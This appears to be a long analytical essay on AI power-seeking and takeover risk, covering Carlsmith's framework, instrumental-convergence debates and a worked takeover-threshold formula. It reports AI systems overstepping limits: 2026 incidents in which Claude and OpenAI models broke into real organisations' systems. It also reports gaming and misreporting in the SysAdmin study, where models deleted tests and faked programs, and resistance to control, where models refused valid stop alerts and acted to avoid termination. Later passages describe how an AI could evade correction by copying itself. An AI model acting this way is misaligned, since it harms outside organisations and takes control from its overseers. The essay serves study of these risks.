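These break-ins required little capability. In the July account, Anthropic reported that the models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had not found any complex vulnerabilities.

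The opportunity came from several people's decisions and oversights. Besides the open connection, Anthropic had left off the safeguards it ships with its released models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. The instructions didn't limit where the models could look for the hidden information. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody intervened. The targets had weak defences, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

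Mythos 5 lacked some of the opportunity at the start. It had no account at the software repository and had difficulty getting one. It tried to obtain money for a service it thought it needed, failed, and eventually found a free alternative. In the terms used by Sharkey and colleagues, publishing the package was among its reachable capabilities but not its contextual ones, while obtaining money was not reachable, at least on this occasion.

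The security company's scanner automatically installed new packages to check them for malware, including this one. Nobody at the company chose to give the model access, and the model had no information about the company when it uploaded the package.

The models were trying to break into something because Anthropic had told them to. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempts to evade oversight. On this evidence, the models had no motive to seize power. There was no disempowerment either, because no one permanently lost control of anything, though the damage was serious for the organisations involved. The repository's own security systems removed the package within an hour.

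The models' behavior was at fault as well as the network settings. In July, Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. By September, it thought it had put too much trust in what the models wrote, and it identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

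The new view was based partly on reruns of the Mythos 5 incident from various points with altered evidence. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's original decision to stop also looked less reassuring, since that model continued the attack in most of the reruns.

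Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the name matched. It treated its access as a sign that the attack was allowed. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic then tested several models in a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after noting that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems. Every model had the same opportunity, so opportunity can't explain the difference.

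### Should people limit power or intelligence?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that people should limit AI's power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They don't think greater intelligence automatically brings more power, because people can decide what an AI system may access. They favour familiar safeguards, such as giving a program only the permissions its job requires, and they expect poorly controlled AI to be bad for business.

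The four incidents fit this view in one respect. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Closing the connection would have worked whatever the models were like.

The usual reply is that a capable enough system will create its own opportunities, and there is now a real example. In July 2026, according to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. The models then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A less capable model would presumably have stayed inside the test environment, so in this case limiting the models' intelligence would also have limited their power.

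The reply can be taken too far. The OpenAI models were already running on a computer, and there was a flaw for them to find. However intelligent they were, they could have done nothing while stored on an unused disk. Developers can also use capable models to find such flaws first, as Anthropic does with its own test environments. A system that escapes one environment still faces further defences, and it would need many more openings, some of them physical, to gain control of armies and power stations.

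A second reply is that competition will lead people to grant the access anyway. Direct evidence on this is mixed. In early April, well before the July disclosures, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new features and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, all to harden its defences. A company under strong competition can evidently restrict access when it is worried enough. But the effort missed evaluations run by third parties, where the break-ins happened. Limiting an AI's power requires finding every route of access, including those through other organisations' systems.

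Anthropic has also traded safety for usefulness. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises meant to teach the model appropriate boundaries and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. The company now considers omitting the exercises a mistake. That decision concerned training rather than access, but a company deciding how many permissions to give an agent faces much the same temptation.

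Narayanan and Kapoor's point about business works best where a careless company bears the consequences itself. Anthropic bore some of the consequences of the 2026 incidents, having to pause tests and explain itself in public, but others fell on organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Where outsiders bear most of the consequences, there is less reason to expect market pressure to keep permissions tight, and doing so would depend more on regulation or liability.

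Limiting an AI system's power seems the better first defence, since people can do it today with tools they understand. But a permission that is safe for one system may let a more capable one reach far more than its owners intended, so a company can't tell which permissions are safe without knowing how capable the system is.

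## The motive to try

Whether an AI system with the ability and opportunity to seize power tries to do so depends on what it wants and what it would risk or give up by trying. Carlsmith's 2021 report argues that AI systems with the wrong objectives will tend to seek power. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, his 2024 post, works out when an AI system would have good reason to seek it.

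### Full and practical PS-alignment

Misaligned power-seeking is when an AI system tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. Carlsmith's grid controller supplies only town A in certain storms. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying only town A, or if it resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid.

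Carlsmith calls a system fully PS-aligned (PS stands for power-seeking) if it would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input that the physical conditions of our universe allow. A system is practically PS-aligned if it would not do so on any input it will actually receive. An input is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended. Rewriting the system's weights doesn't count as an input, so a system can be fully PS-aligned even if new weights would make it seek power, just as a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could make him disloyal.

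Suppose the grid controller would seize the neighbouring region's network if three of its own power stations failed in the same minute. Then it is not fully PS-aligned. But if three stations never fail together, it is practically PS-aligned for its whole working life, and people may never discover the flaw.

Practical PS-alignment determines whether anything bad happens. Full PS-alignment is safer to rely on because it doesn't require anyone to predict or control which inputs the system will encounter. Since a leaked password is an input, the same system may be practically PS-aligned at a company that guards its passwords but not at one that leaves them in logs.

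### Instrumental convergence

The usual explanation for why a system with a flawed goal would seek power is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with many different goals will seek power because it helps with most goals. Bostrom lists things that nearly any agent would find useful, including surviving, keeping its present goals, becoming smarter, improving its technology and gaining resources.

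Carlsmith's version is narrower, covering only APS systems that are not fully aligned and that sometimes plan, with strategic awareness, in pursuit of problematic objectives. He expects that, by default, such systems will not be fully PS-aligned either.

An experiment at OpenAI produced a rudimentary example of AIs seeking control of objects because it helped them achieve their goals. Researchers trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. They rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them, but gave no reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks. The seekers learned to climb in using a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. It is unclear how much the AIs planned, though, and the researchers weren't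 trying to discourage this behaviour, whereas a company would try to stop its data-centre software from collecting passwords.

Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim, not a conceptual truth. A grid controller could, without contradiction, plan cleverly to favour town A but never consider plans that involve gaining power. Training might well produce such systems, since developers will penalise any power-seeking they notice. The controller might also consider those plans but reject them because its objectives, though flawed, count heavily against them.

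Carlsmith doubts that the first kind of controller would be easy to build. Its planning would have to keep skipping options that it could recognise and that would serve its goal, which Carlsmith calls "a delicate dance". But only evidence about real systems can settle this, and Carlsmith names instrumental convergence as one of the points where the overall argument is most likely to mislead.

Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that the system would seek power on at least one input. In replies to a critic of the 2024 post, Carlsmith acknowledges that it takes much more to show that the system will seek power on the inputs it actually receives. That requires a broad assessment of how well people can control the system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances.

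### What a rational attempt requires

Carlsmith's framework focuses on the extreme case, an AI that chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to lead to takeover. It assumes that the AI weighs its options more or less rationally and has a fairly accurate idea of its chances. The requirements come in three groups.

To meet the agential prerequisites, the AI has to be able to search for plans, choose between them and carry them out. Planning also has to determine what it does in the case at hand, since a language model may be able to plan well and still produce a particular answer without planning. The AI has to stick to its plan over time, and its search has to include a plan for taking over.

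An AI's search for plans might leave out takeover for two different reasons. Someone you send for coffee doesn't consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it, and would dismiss the idea if it came up. A sociopath might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour, but would do it if the thought occurred. An AI like the sociopath is safe only as long as it doesn't think of taking over.

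The goal-content prerequisites concern what the AI cares about. It has to care at least partly about causing outcomes in the world, because power is useful for causing outcomes. It also has to care about a period long enough for the takeover to succeed and the new power to be useful. For example, an AI that cares only about delivering coffee within the next five minutes has no use for a takeover that takes a month.

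Carlsmith regards the time horizon of an AI's goals as a weak point in the usual case for concern. Companies will want AI systems that can make money over the next year, but this doesn't show that those systems will care about the rest of history.

Finally, the AI's incentives have to favour its best takeover plan over its best alternative. Carlsmith breaks these incentives into five factors, which apply on a small scale to the data-centre system that wants to maximise completed jobs:

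| Factor | What it measures | In the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction without a takeover | How much the AI values its best benign alternative | Jobs completed if it politely asks for the repairs to wait |
| Ambition | How much it values the result of a successful takeover, leaving aside the steps on the way | Jobs completed if nobody can switch the machines off |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes the things it would have to do on the way | Reluctance to deceive the staff or lock them out |
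| Chance of success | Its own estimate that the plan would work | The odds that the lock-out holds |
| Aversion to failure | How bad it considers a failed attempt | Jobs lost if the staff wipe the system |

### The threshold for trying

A simplified formula illustrates how the five factors combine. The AI tries only if

pS + (1 − p)F > B

Here p is the chance of success, S is the value of success after subtracting whatever the AI dislikes doing to get there, F is the value of failure and B is the value of the best alternative. Ambition and inhibition are both part of S. As long as success is better than failure, rearranging the formula gives the chance of success above which an attempt is worthwhile:

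p* = (B − F) / (S − F)

If the AI values success at S = 100, failure at F = 0 and its best alternative at B = 80, the threshold is 80/100, so it tries only if it thinks its chance of success is above 0.8. If failure is much worse for it, with F = −100, the threshold rises to 180/200, or 0.9. Stronger inhibitions also raise the threshold, by lowering S. With F back at 0, lowering S from 100 to 85 raises the threshold to about 0.94, and if S falls below 80, the AI won't try even if it is certain to succeed. With S = 100 and F = 0 again, but a best alternative worth only 20, a chance of just over 0.2 is enough.

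The formula shows that motive depends on capability and opportunity. Suppose the data-centre system has the first set of values, with a threshold of 0.8. While the passwords are secret, it estimates its chance of a successful lock-out at 0.3 and does not attempt one. A leaked password and a software update then raise the chance to 0.85, which makes an attempt worthwhile even though the system's goals have not changed. Good behaviour when success is unlikely is therefore a poor guide to what a system would do with better odds.

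The other values can change too. A more capable system may be able to achieve more by honest means, which raises B. If a company promises to retrain a system after a failed attempt rather than delete it, failure is less bad for the system, which lowers the threshold. Since p is the system's own estimate, an overconfident system might make an attempt that has almost no chance of working.

### The assumption that takeover is easy

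Carlsmith also uses the 2024 framework to restate what he calls the classic argument for AI risk, found in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and in much of Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Its first premise is that people will build AIs that meet the agential and goal-content prerequisites, because good assistants need to plan and get results. Its second premise, on which the rest of the argument depends heavily, is that some of these AIs will be able to take over very easily, with a very high chance of success and by many different routes.

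If a takeover is nearly certain to succeed, the AI hardly needs to consider what happens if it fails. Its inhibitions also matter less, because an AI with many routes to takeover can probably find one that doesn't conflict with them. For example, if its developers have trained it not to lie, it may find a way to mislead people that doesn't meet its internal definition of lying. A slight preference for the world after a takeover is then enough to give it a motive to try.

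Bostrom's example of an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip shows how slight that preference can be. The AI makes its paperclip and then takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. In the formula, being 99.9% sure of having made a paperclip might be worth 99.9 to the AI, complete certainty 100, and failure 0. The AI would then need a 99.9% chance of success to justify trying. Carlsmith points out that a 1% risk of being shut down and having the paperclip destroyed would be enough to make the plan look unappealing.

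Carlsmith doubts even the slight preference. You might like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but not if you could only get it by bombing it flat. Or you might care about making one paperclip and also about spending the week with your family, in which case you would stay at home and accept being a little less sure that the paperclip gets made. The classic argument can still work in such cases if the AI is powerful enough to take the kingdom undamaged and see its family too, but the argument then depends on even greater capability.

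If takeover is difficult, or possible only by a few routes, the AI has to weigh what it would gain from success against what it would lose from failure. If every route involves hacking data centres or lying to people, even fairly crude training against hacking and lying might be enough to stop it from trying. Carlsmith knows of no very clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking from AIs at this level, only a list of challenges that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier. These weaker systems still matter a great deal, because people may want their help with alignment research and cybersecurity before stronger ones arrive.

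### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's framework, argues that a takeover can be possible and easy without being rational. An AI that wants paperclips could sell its services and buy a huge number of them. Seizing the world would mean a wasteful war that the AI might lose. Other AIs would also have reason to resist if its victory would frustrate their goals. In an April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he predicts that AIs with goals unlike ours will campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade with people.

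Barnett also thinks the usual case for takeover proves too much. Almost no one else on Earth fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him.

One commenter replied that Barnett was really disputing the assumption that takeover is easy, since the costs of war and the risk of defeat would make it hard. Barnett said that this missed the point, because as takeover becomes easier, its advantage over compromise may also shrink. An AI might calculate that taking over would leave it one paperclip worse off, and so decide against it. In the formula, S would then be below B, and no chance of success would be high enough to justify trying. Carlsmith's framework already allows for this, so the disagreement is about how large S and B are likely to be.

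Another commenter expects B to be close to zero, because an AI whose values hardly overlap with ours would get very little from anything we offered. If S is 100, F is 0 and B is 5, the AI needs only a 5% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. The commenter also worries that an AI with reasons to behave well would choose plans that look harmless while gradually improving its position.

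A third objection was that AIs could cause a disaster legally rather than violently, for instance by lobbying for permission to run robot factories whose waste heat boils the oceans. Barnett would count boiling the oceans as violence, but concedes that his argument doesn't cover a peaceful handover of control.

Barnett seems right that an AI wouldn't necessarily try to take over just because it would be easy. His comparison with other people is weaker, because they are about as powerful as he is and live under the same laws. A lot depends on what people would still have to offer an AI that could do every job better and more cheaply. If they had almost nothing to offer, the AI's main reason to leave us in charge would be to avoid losses in a fight, and those would be small if takeover is easy.

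People can also try to raise B on purpose. Salib and Goldstein (2026, *Virginia Law Review*) propose giving AIs basic private-law rights, such as the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals that benefit both sides, and peace would become the better strategy for each. This would work only if the AIs expected the rights to last, because they would have little reason to value rights they thought people would soon revoke.

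### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Philosophers have raised a similar problem with instrumental convergence itself. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. In Gallow's example, which resembles Carlsmith's billion-dollar company, the money would be useful but not worth the time and the risk of failing. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* moves directly from the first to the second, arguing that because disempowering humanity is useful for many misaligned goals, AIs with such goals will try to do it.

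Gallow then asks what a superintelligent agent would probably do if its desires were random. He finds three tendencies: to leave less to chance, to preserve its present desires, and to make choices that give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to seek survival, self-improvement or resources. For example, an agent that only wants to bring you milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to gather resources.

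The obvious weakness is that real desires aren't random. An agent that likes one outcome will usually like similar ones, and training pushes AI systems towards some goals more than others. Gallow replies that treating desires as random was the most natural way to interpret the hypothesis, and that anyone who rejects it should say which spread of desires they have in mind. Even the tendency to preserve desires is in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

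*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims that people often confuse. The weakest is that power would help many agents achieve their goals. A stronger claim is that many agents are likely to pursue power. The strongest is that many are likely to pursue it to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. An argument for takeover risk needs the strongest claim, but most of the evidence supports the weakest.

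Thorstad would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if there were no risk of getting caught, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to survival, since staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which can seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because they care at least a little about people in other countries.

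Slight misalignment is therefore not enough to give an AI a motive to take over. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but that gives it no reason to overthrow anyone. Thorstad argues that to support the strongest claim, the AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else enough to outweigh it.

Thorstad doubts that training will go so badly wrong, partly because language models understand morality quite well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can show moral understanding in a chat without being guided by it when it acts. The Claude models that broke into real companies in 2026 wrote plausible justifications while doing so.

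Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power-seeking is the norm. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we shuffle the values it places on the ten states, shutting down will be the best choice only one time in ten. The theorem generalises this to say that, for most ways of shuffling an agent's values, the agent does at least as well by keeping more options open.

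Thorstad replies that nobody's values come from shuffling. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her also has the option of blackmailing or murdering her. Each additional crime available to this person increases the number of shuffled value systems that favour crime, but it doesn't make them any more likely to commit one.

A second objection is that, by the same reasoning, the danger would be easy to fix. If the single shutdown state were replaced with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep, then counting states would imply that most agents prefer Dreamland. One could reply that a clever agent would see all these states as much the same, but then counting states was a poor way to predict its behaviour.

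### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney (2025) responds to both critics in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and finds some truth in instrumental convergence. Tarsney defines an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of odds over outcomes, that it can bring about. If one option lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the option expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly does, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even accept some risk to get it. Under this definition, surviving usually gives an agent more power than being destroyed, because an agent that survives can always do nothing.

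Most real options are harder to compare. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and leaves the rest at about 8% each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the others equally will choose the first option, while an agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the rest will choose the second. Nobody can say which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict the choices of agents with unknown goals.

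The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goals, no other position serves them better, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore a better guide to the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining such power, unless they are already doing very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it. It may be of little use in a world of many rival powers, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power.

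Tarsney and Carlsmith argue differently but reach a similar conclusion, that the easier it is for an AI to get overwhelming power, the less anyone needs to know about its goals to be worried. Barnett can accept this, because he doubts that any single AI will ever be able to get such power easily. Tarsney also leaves open whether real AIs will have anything like random goals, and whether one agent's power has to come at another's expense. It may not. If everyone in a group of friends would go along with any pizza topping that someone else suggested, each of them has absolute power over the topping without reducing anyone else's.

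### The SysAdmin study

Researchers can at least check whether current models take extra power when it might help with ordinary work. *SysAdmin*, published in July 2026, tested seven models as administrators of a simulated Linux computer. Each run consisted of ten maintenance, configuration and security tasks in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. The researchers chose tasks that a model could complete without extra power, but where extra power might seem useful. For instance, a model setting up secure logins could also add its own key to keep its access permanently.

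The study had four conditions. The instructions included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, both warnings, or neither. With ten runs per model in each condition, the total was 2,800 tasks.

Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the records. It flagged power-seeking in 51 tasks, or 1.8%, and human reviewers agreed with it on 40 of them. After correction for the judge's errors, the rates for the seven models ranged from 0 to 5.56%. Threatening termination didn't raise the average rate, which before correction was 1% with the threat alone and 2% with neither warning. To check that the judge could recognise power-seeking, the researchers told a model to seek power in 40 separate trials, and the judge flagged every one.

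Some of the cases that counted look fairly innocent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, and the researchers attributed much of it to hallucination. The model could see the names of upcoming tasks, so it guessed what they involved and started on them early. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed that its pass rate had dropped to 69% and repaired earlier work, openly stating that it was doing so to avoid termination. This is a kind of self-preservation, but the model pursued it by doing its assigned job better.

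The low rates are good evidence that these models rarely grab extra access during routine work. But the researchers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed as harmless, and blatant power-seeking on instruction is easier to spot than the subtle kind. The runs were also short and always used the same tasks in the same order. Most importantly, the sandbox contained no power worth having, so even a very ambitious AI would have had little reason to try. The results therefore can't show what such an AI would do with a real chance of success.

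### Cheating is not yet a motive to take over

*SysAdmin* also found more pronounced misbehaviour of other kinds, which it scored separately. GPT-5.2 struggled for 15 turns to set up a server, then deleted the script that tested it. GPT-5-mini couldn't build a database program, so it wrote a fake one that gave the answers needed to pass the test. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the literal requirements of a task while defeating its purpose.

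Gaming a test takes very little of what a takeover requires. The model achieves its objective as soon as the test passes, so it doesn't need long-term goals or a use for power. Gaming a test therefore doesn't show that a model is planning a takeover. It does show that the model's objective isn't quite the one its developers intended, and it suggests weak inhibitions, at least against tampering with checks on its own work. Inhibition is one of the five factors that could hold back a system with more ambitious goals.

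Like takeover, cheating depends on capability, opportunity and motive. Grok 4 Fast almost never cheated, apparently because it gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns. It never opened the test files, so it had no information about what it would have had to fake. It also completed at most 43% of its tasks, compared with up to 75% for GPT-5.2.

Some models also refused to stop when told to. During the runs, the researchers sent a security alert, with a valid code, telling the model to abandon its task. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. This looks more like resistance to human control, although the models said they refused because the message might be forged. Opus 4.6 noted that the alert had arrived as an ordinary user message and suggested that an attacker had stolen the code. An AI protecting its own power might give the same reason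 as one guarding against hackers, and either would be hard to stop in an emergency.

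## From an attempt to lasting disempowerment

The models that refused to stop in the *SysAdmin* study did no harm because the computer they were administering was simulated. A system that seriously tried to seize power would have to beat the people trying to stop it, first in one place and then across the world, and then keep beating them indefinitely. Even if it gained enormous power, humans might still have a lot of power too.

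### Power over people and power to do things

A simple argument for expecting disempowerment is that AIs will gain power, and whenever one side gains power, another side loses it. Bales thinks this argument fails because it uses "power" in two senses.

Power over someone is roughly the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. If that power is illegitimate, the other person is worse off by definition. It can also be legitimate, as when a good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, and the players agree to this and benefit from it.

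Power to do things is the capacity to take a wide range of actions. One person can gain it without anyone else losing it, as in Tarsney's example of pizza toppings. The usual reasons for expecting AIs to seek power, such as the usefulness of money, concern this kind of power, so it doesn't follow from them that people will lose power.

Bales offers two better arguments. One is that an AI might want power over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. This argument works only if the AI is strong enough to control people but still weak enough to benefit from their work or be threatened by their anger. Bales calls this range of ability the Goldilocks zone and doesn't assume that it exists. Force would also have to work better than trade. Like Barnett, Bales doubts that it always would, partly because people would fight back using whatever AIs they still controlled.

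The other argument is that an AI might take resources that people need, without caring about people at all. This doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, but it does require the AI to have very broad goals. A stock-trading system that only has to advise on one trade in the next minute needs few resources. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, could use unlimited resources.

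Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AIs turn out as Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine them, but that the arguments for expecting such AIs are speculative. This seems fair, and it means that we can't conclude that humans will be disempowered just from a forecast that AIs will be very powerful.

### "Nearly all" and "permanent"

Carlsmith's argument requires that AI systems permanently disempower roughly all of humanity. "Roughly all" allows a few people to keep some influence, such as the owners of a company whose AIs still obey them.

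This condition makes disempowerment slightly broader than what Bales calls disenfranchisement, in which no process with humans at its centre shapes civilisation. If a single dictator ruled the world through obedient AIs, nearly all humans would have lost their power, but humanity wouldn't be disenfranchised in Bales's sense because a human would still be in charge.

Disempowered people couldn't change course even if nearly all of them wanted to and acted together. Most people today have almost no power over the future as individuals, since one vote rarely decides an election, but together they do decide elections, and strikes and revolts have brought down governments.

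People can be disempowered and still live well. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of Earth's resources while AIs use the rest of the Milky Way to build their own civilisation. The AIs might leave Earth alone because they care about people a little, or because people have weapons that would do the AIs too much damage in an invasion. Humans would run their own affairs but have no say in almost everything else. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment, which depends on whether humanity's "collective future" means only what happens to people or everything civilisation might become.

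Permanence is the hardest condition to check. A government that loses its capital to rebels may return to power within a year. People in the first year of AI rule couldn't know whether it would last, and could only judge whether they still had any way to end it.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

If humanity went extinct, it would almost certainly lose its influence. Bales mentions an odd exception in which AIs carry out a plan that humans left behind. People could survive for a very long time without being in charge, so disempowerment doesn't imply extinction. It would still make extinction more likely, because many of the decisions that affect humanity's survival are now made by people who want it to survive.

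Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically have. Unlike a claim about disempowerment, a claim that something is an existential catastrophe depends on what is valuable. Carlsmith borrows the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts any new moral agents we create as part of "humanity". A world run by AIs is therefore not automatically a catastrophe, and Carlsmith needs a separate premise to say that it would be one.

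Carlsmith thinks that permanent, unintended disempowerment would very probably be an existential catastrophe, though he admits he hasn't thought about this premise much. You could reject it if you expected the AIs to create a good future, perhaps because all sufficiently intelligent minds end up with the right values, or because the AIs would be conscious and happy. Carlsmith doubts that intelligence leads to good values, since an AI programmed to lose at chess won't start trying to win as it gets cleverer.

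An existential catastrophe could also happen without disempowerment. For example, the survivors of a terrible nuclear war might still be free to decide what to do with what remained.

### The stages after an attempt begins

Suppose the data-centre system locks out the staff and the electrician fails to cut the power. This is a local success, and it required only one badly defended target. It could quickly cause serious damage if hospitals or banks depended on those machines.

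The system then has to escape what Carlsmith calls correction, in which people notice its behaviour and stop it from getting or keeping the power it seeks. A laboratory that notices an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can easily shut the AI down, but correction is much harder if the AI has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

To expand globally, the system would need money, computers and probably factories, as well as people to work for it until robots could do everything. To make its control permanent, it would also have to keep the electricity on and replace broken machines indefinitely, without help from anyone who wanted it gone.

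The stages may not come in this order. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, because seizing power wouldn't yet be worth the risk of getting caught. It could become essential to many governments and companies before doing any damage.

### A trillion dollars of damage

Carlsmith's fourth premise is that misaligned power-seeking will have a high impact, such as more than a trillion dollars of total damage. Carlsmith sees a very big difference between this and the fifth premise, which is that the power-seeking will grow from there until it disempowers humanity.

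Carlsmith's premise requires AIs to do a trillion dollars of damage worldwide. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which Carlsmith puts at $160 billion. The Chernobyl disaster cost about $770 billion, and one estimate of the cost of Covid-19 to the United States alone is $16 trillion. By that estimate, Covid-19 did about 16 times the required damage in one country, and humans stayed in charge throughout. A trillion dollars of damage therefore doesn't show that humans have lost control. It could also be the total from thousands of separate thefts and acts of sabotage by AIs that never worked together.

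However, these comparisons are too reassuring in one respect. Unlike nuclear contamination, which is just hard to clean up, a power-seeking AI would be trying to spread. AIs could also do that much damage only after many earlier safeguards had failed. Carlsmith thinks people would still be slightly more likely than not to avoid disempowerment at that point, but says things would be "looking dire".

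### Warning shots

One reason for hope is that weak systems will probably misbehave before strong ones do. Carlsmith calls it a "warning shot" when a fairly weak but strategically aware system seeks power and people correct it. Weak systems are easier to stop and worse at predicting when they will get caught. Researchers may try to provoke such behaviour early, in contained environments, so that people have more time to act on the warning.

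The 2026 incidents at least resemble warning shots, since Carlsmith lists unauthorised access and escapes from contained environments among the signs that should worry us. But Anthropic's incidents are better evidence of recklessness than of a desire for power.

Carlsmith thinks relying on warning shots is overoptimistic, partly because noticing a problem doesn't solve it. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. The bad behaviour then becomes rarer in tests, but the goal behind it stays the same.

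More capable systems may also give fewer warnings because they are better at predicting what people will notice. A model that can recognise a test, as the newer Claude models did in Anthropic's simulated exercise, may behave differently outside the test. A falling number of incidents therefore does not necessarily mean that models are becoming safer.

Some people may ignore the warnings. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions continued. The comparison isn't exact, because harm from AI could be more sudden and easier to trace to whoever caused it.

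### Recalls, laws and rival AIs

A serious incident could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. Carlsmith gives some encouraging precedents. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, perhaps less than they should. People have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons, although it might have been useful to somebody. Carlsmith also suspects that in 1950 he would have expected more countries to have nuclear weapons by now.

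A company can recall a model by switching it off on the company's own servers, but it can't recall copies that the model has hidden elsewhere. Laws take time to pass, and there may not be much time if AIs are doing most of the research that produces better AIs. If safe systems are more expensive or less capable than risky ones, careful companies will be at a disadvantage unless everyone has to follow the same rules.

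Other AIs could also help, since trustworthy ones could defend humans and misaligned ones could obstruct one another. But a fight between misaligned AIs could end with one of them in charge, or with several dividing the world. Carlsmith considers the human position tenuous if nearly all of the most capable systems seek power in unintended ways and control most economic growth, whichever of them wins.

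In an open conflict, AIs would have some advantages over people. Biological weapons wouldn't hurt them, and threats of retaliation might not deter them if they had backups in unknown places. People would also have advantages, such as infrastructure built for human use.

### Sharing power

The outcome could also be a compromise. Carlsmith imagines an AI with so many backup copies that people could get rid of it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. People might decide to tolerate it instead and try to confine it to a limited domain.

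This wouldn't be disempowerment as long as humans kept a real say in what happened. But Carlsmith doubts that it would be stable. An AI with long-term goals that had already taken power against people's wishes would have reason to take more, and it would keep getting chances to. A balance of threats, like the one that protects Earth in Bales's galaxy example, might last longer, but only until one side found a way around the other's weapons.

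Carlsmith thinks that choosing to share power with AIs may eventually be the right thing to do, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, and that some AIs might have a just claim to political rights. He wants people to make that choice knowingly, rather than have it forced on them by systems they have lost control of.

### Five routes without a takeover attempt

Humanity could also lose its power without any AI trying to seize it. The table shows what would still have to be true.

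| Route | Capability | Opportunity | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | AIs can replace people in most important roles | Companies, governments and individuals give AIs those roles | No AI needs to want power |
| Passive loss of control | AIs are useful enough for people to rely on them | People stop checking what the AIs do | No AI needs to want power |
| Deliberate handover | AIs can govern, or people believe they can | People grant it openly | No AI needs to want power |
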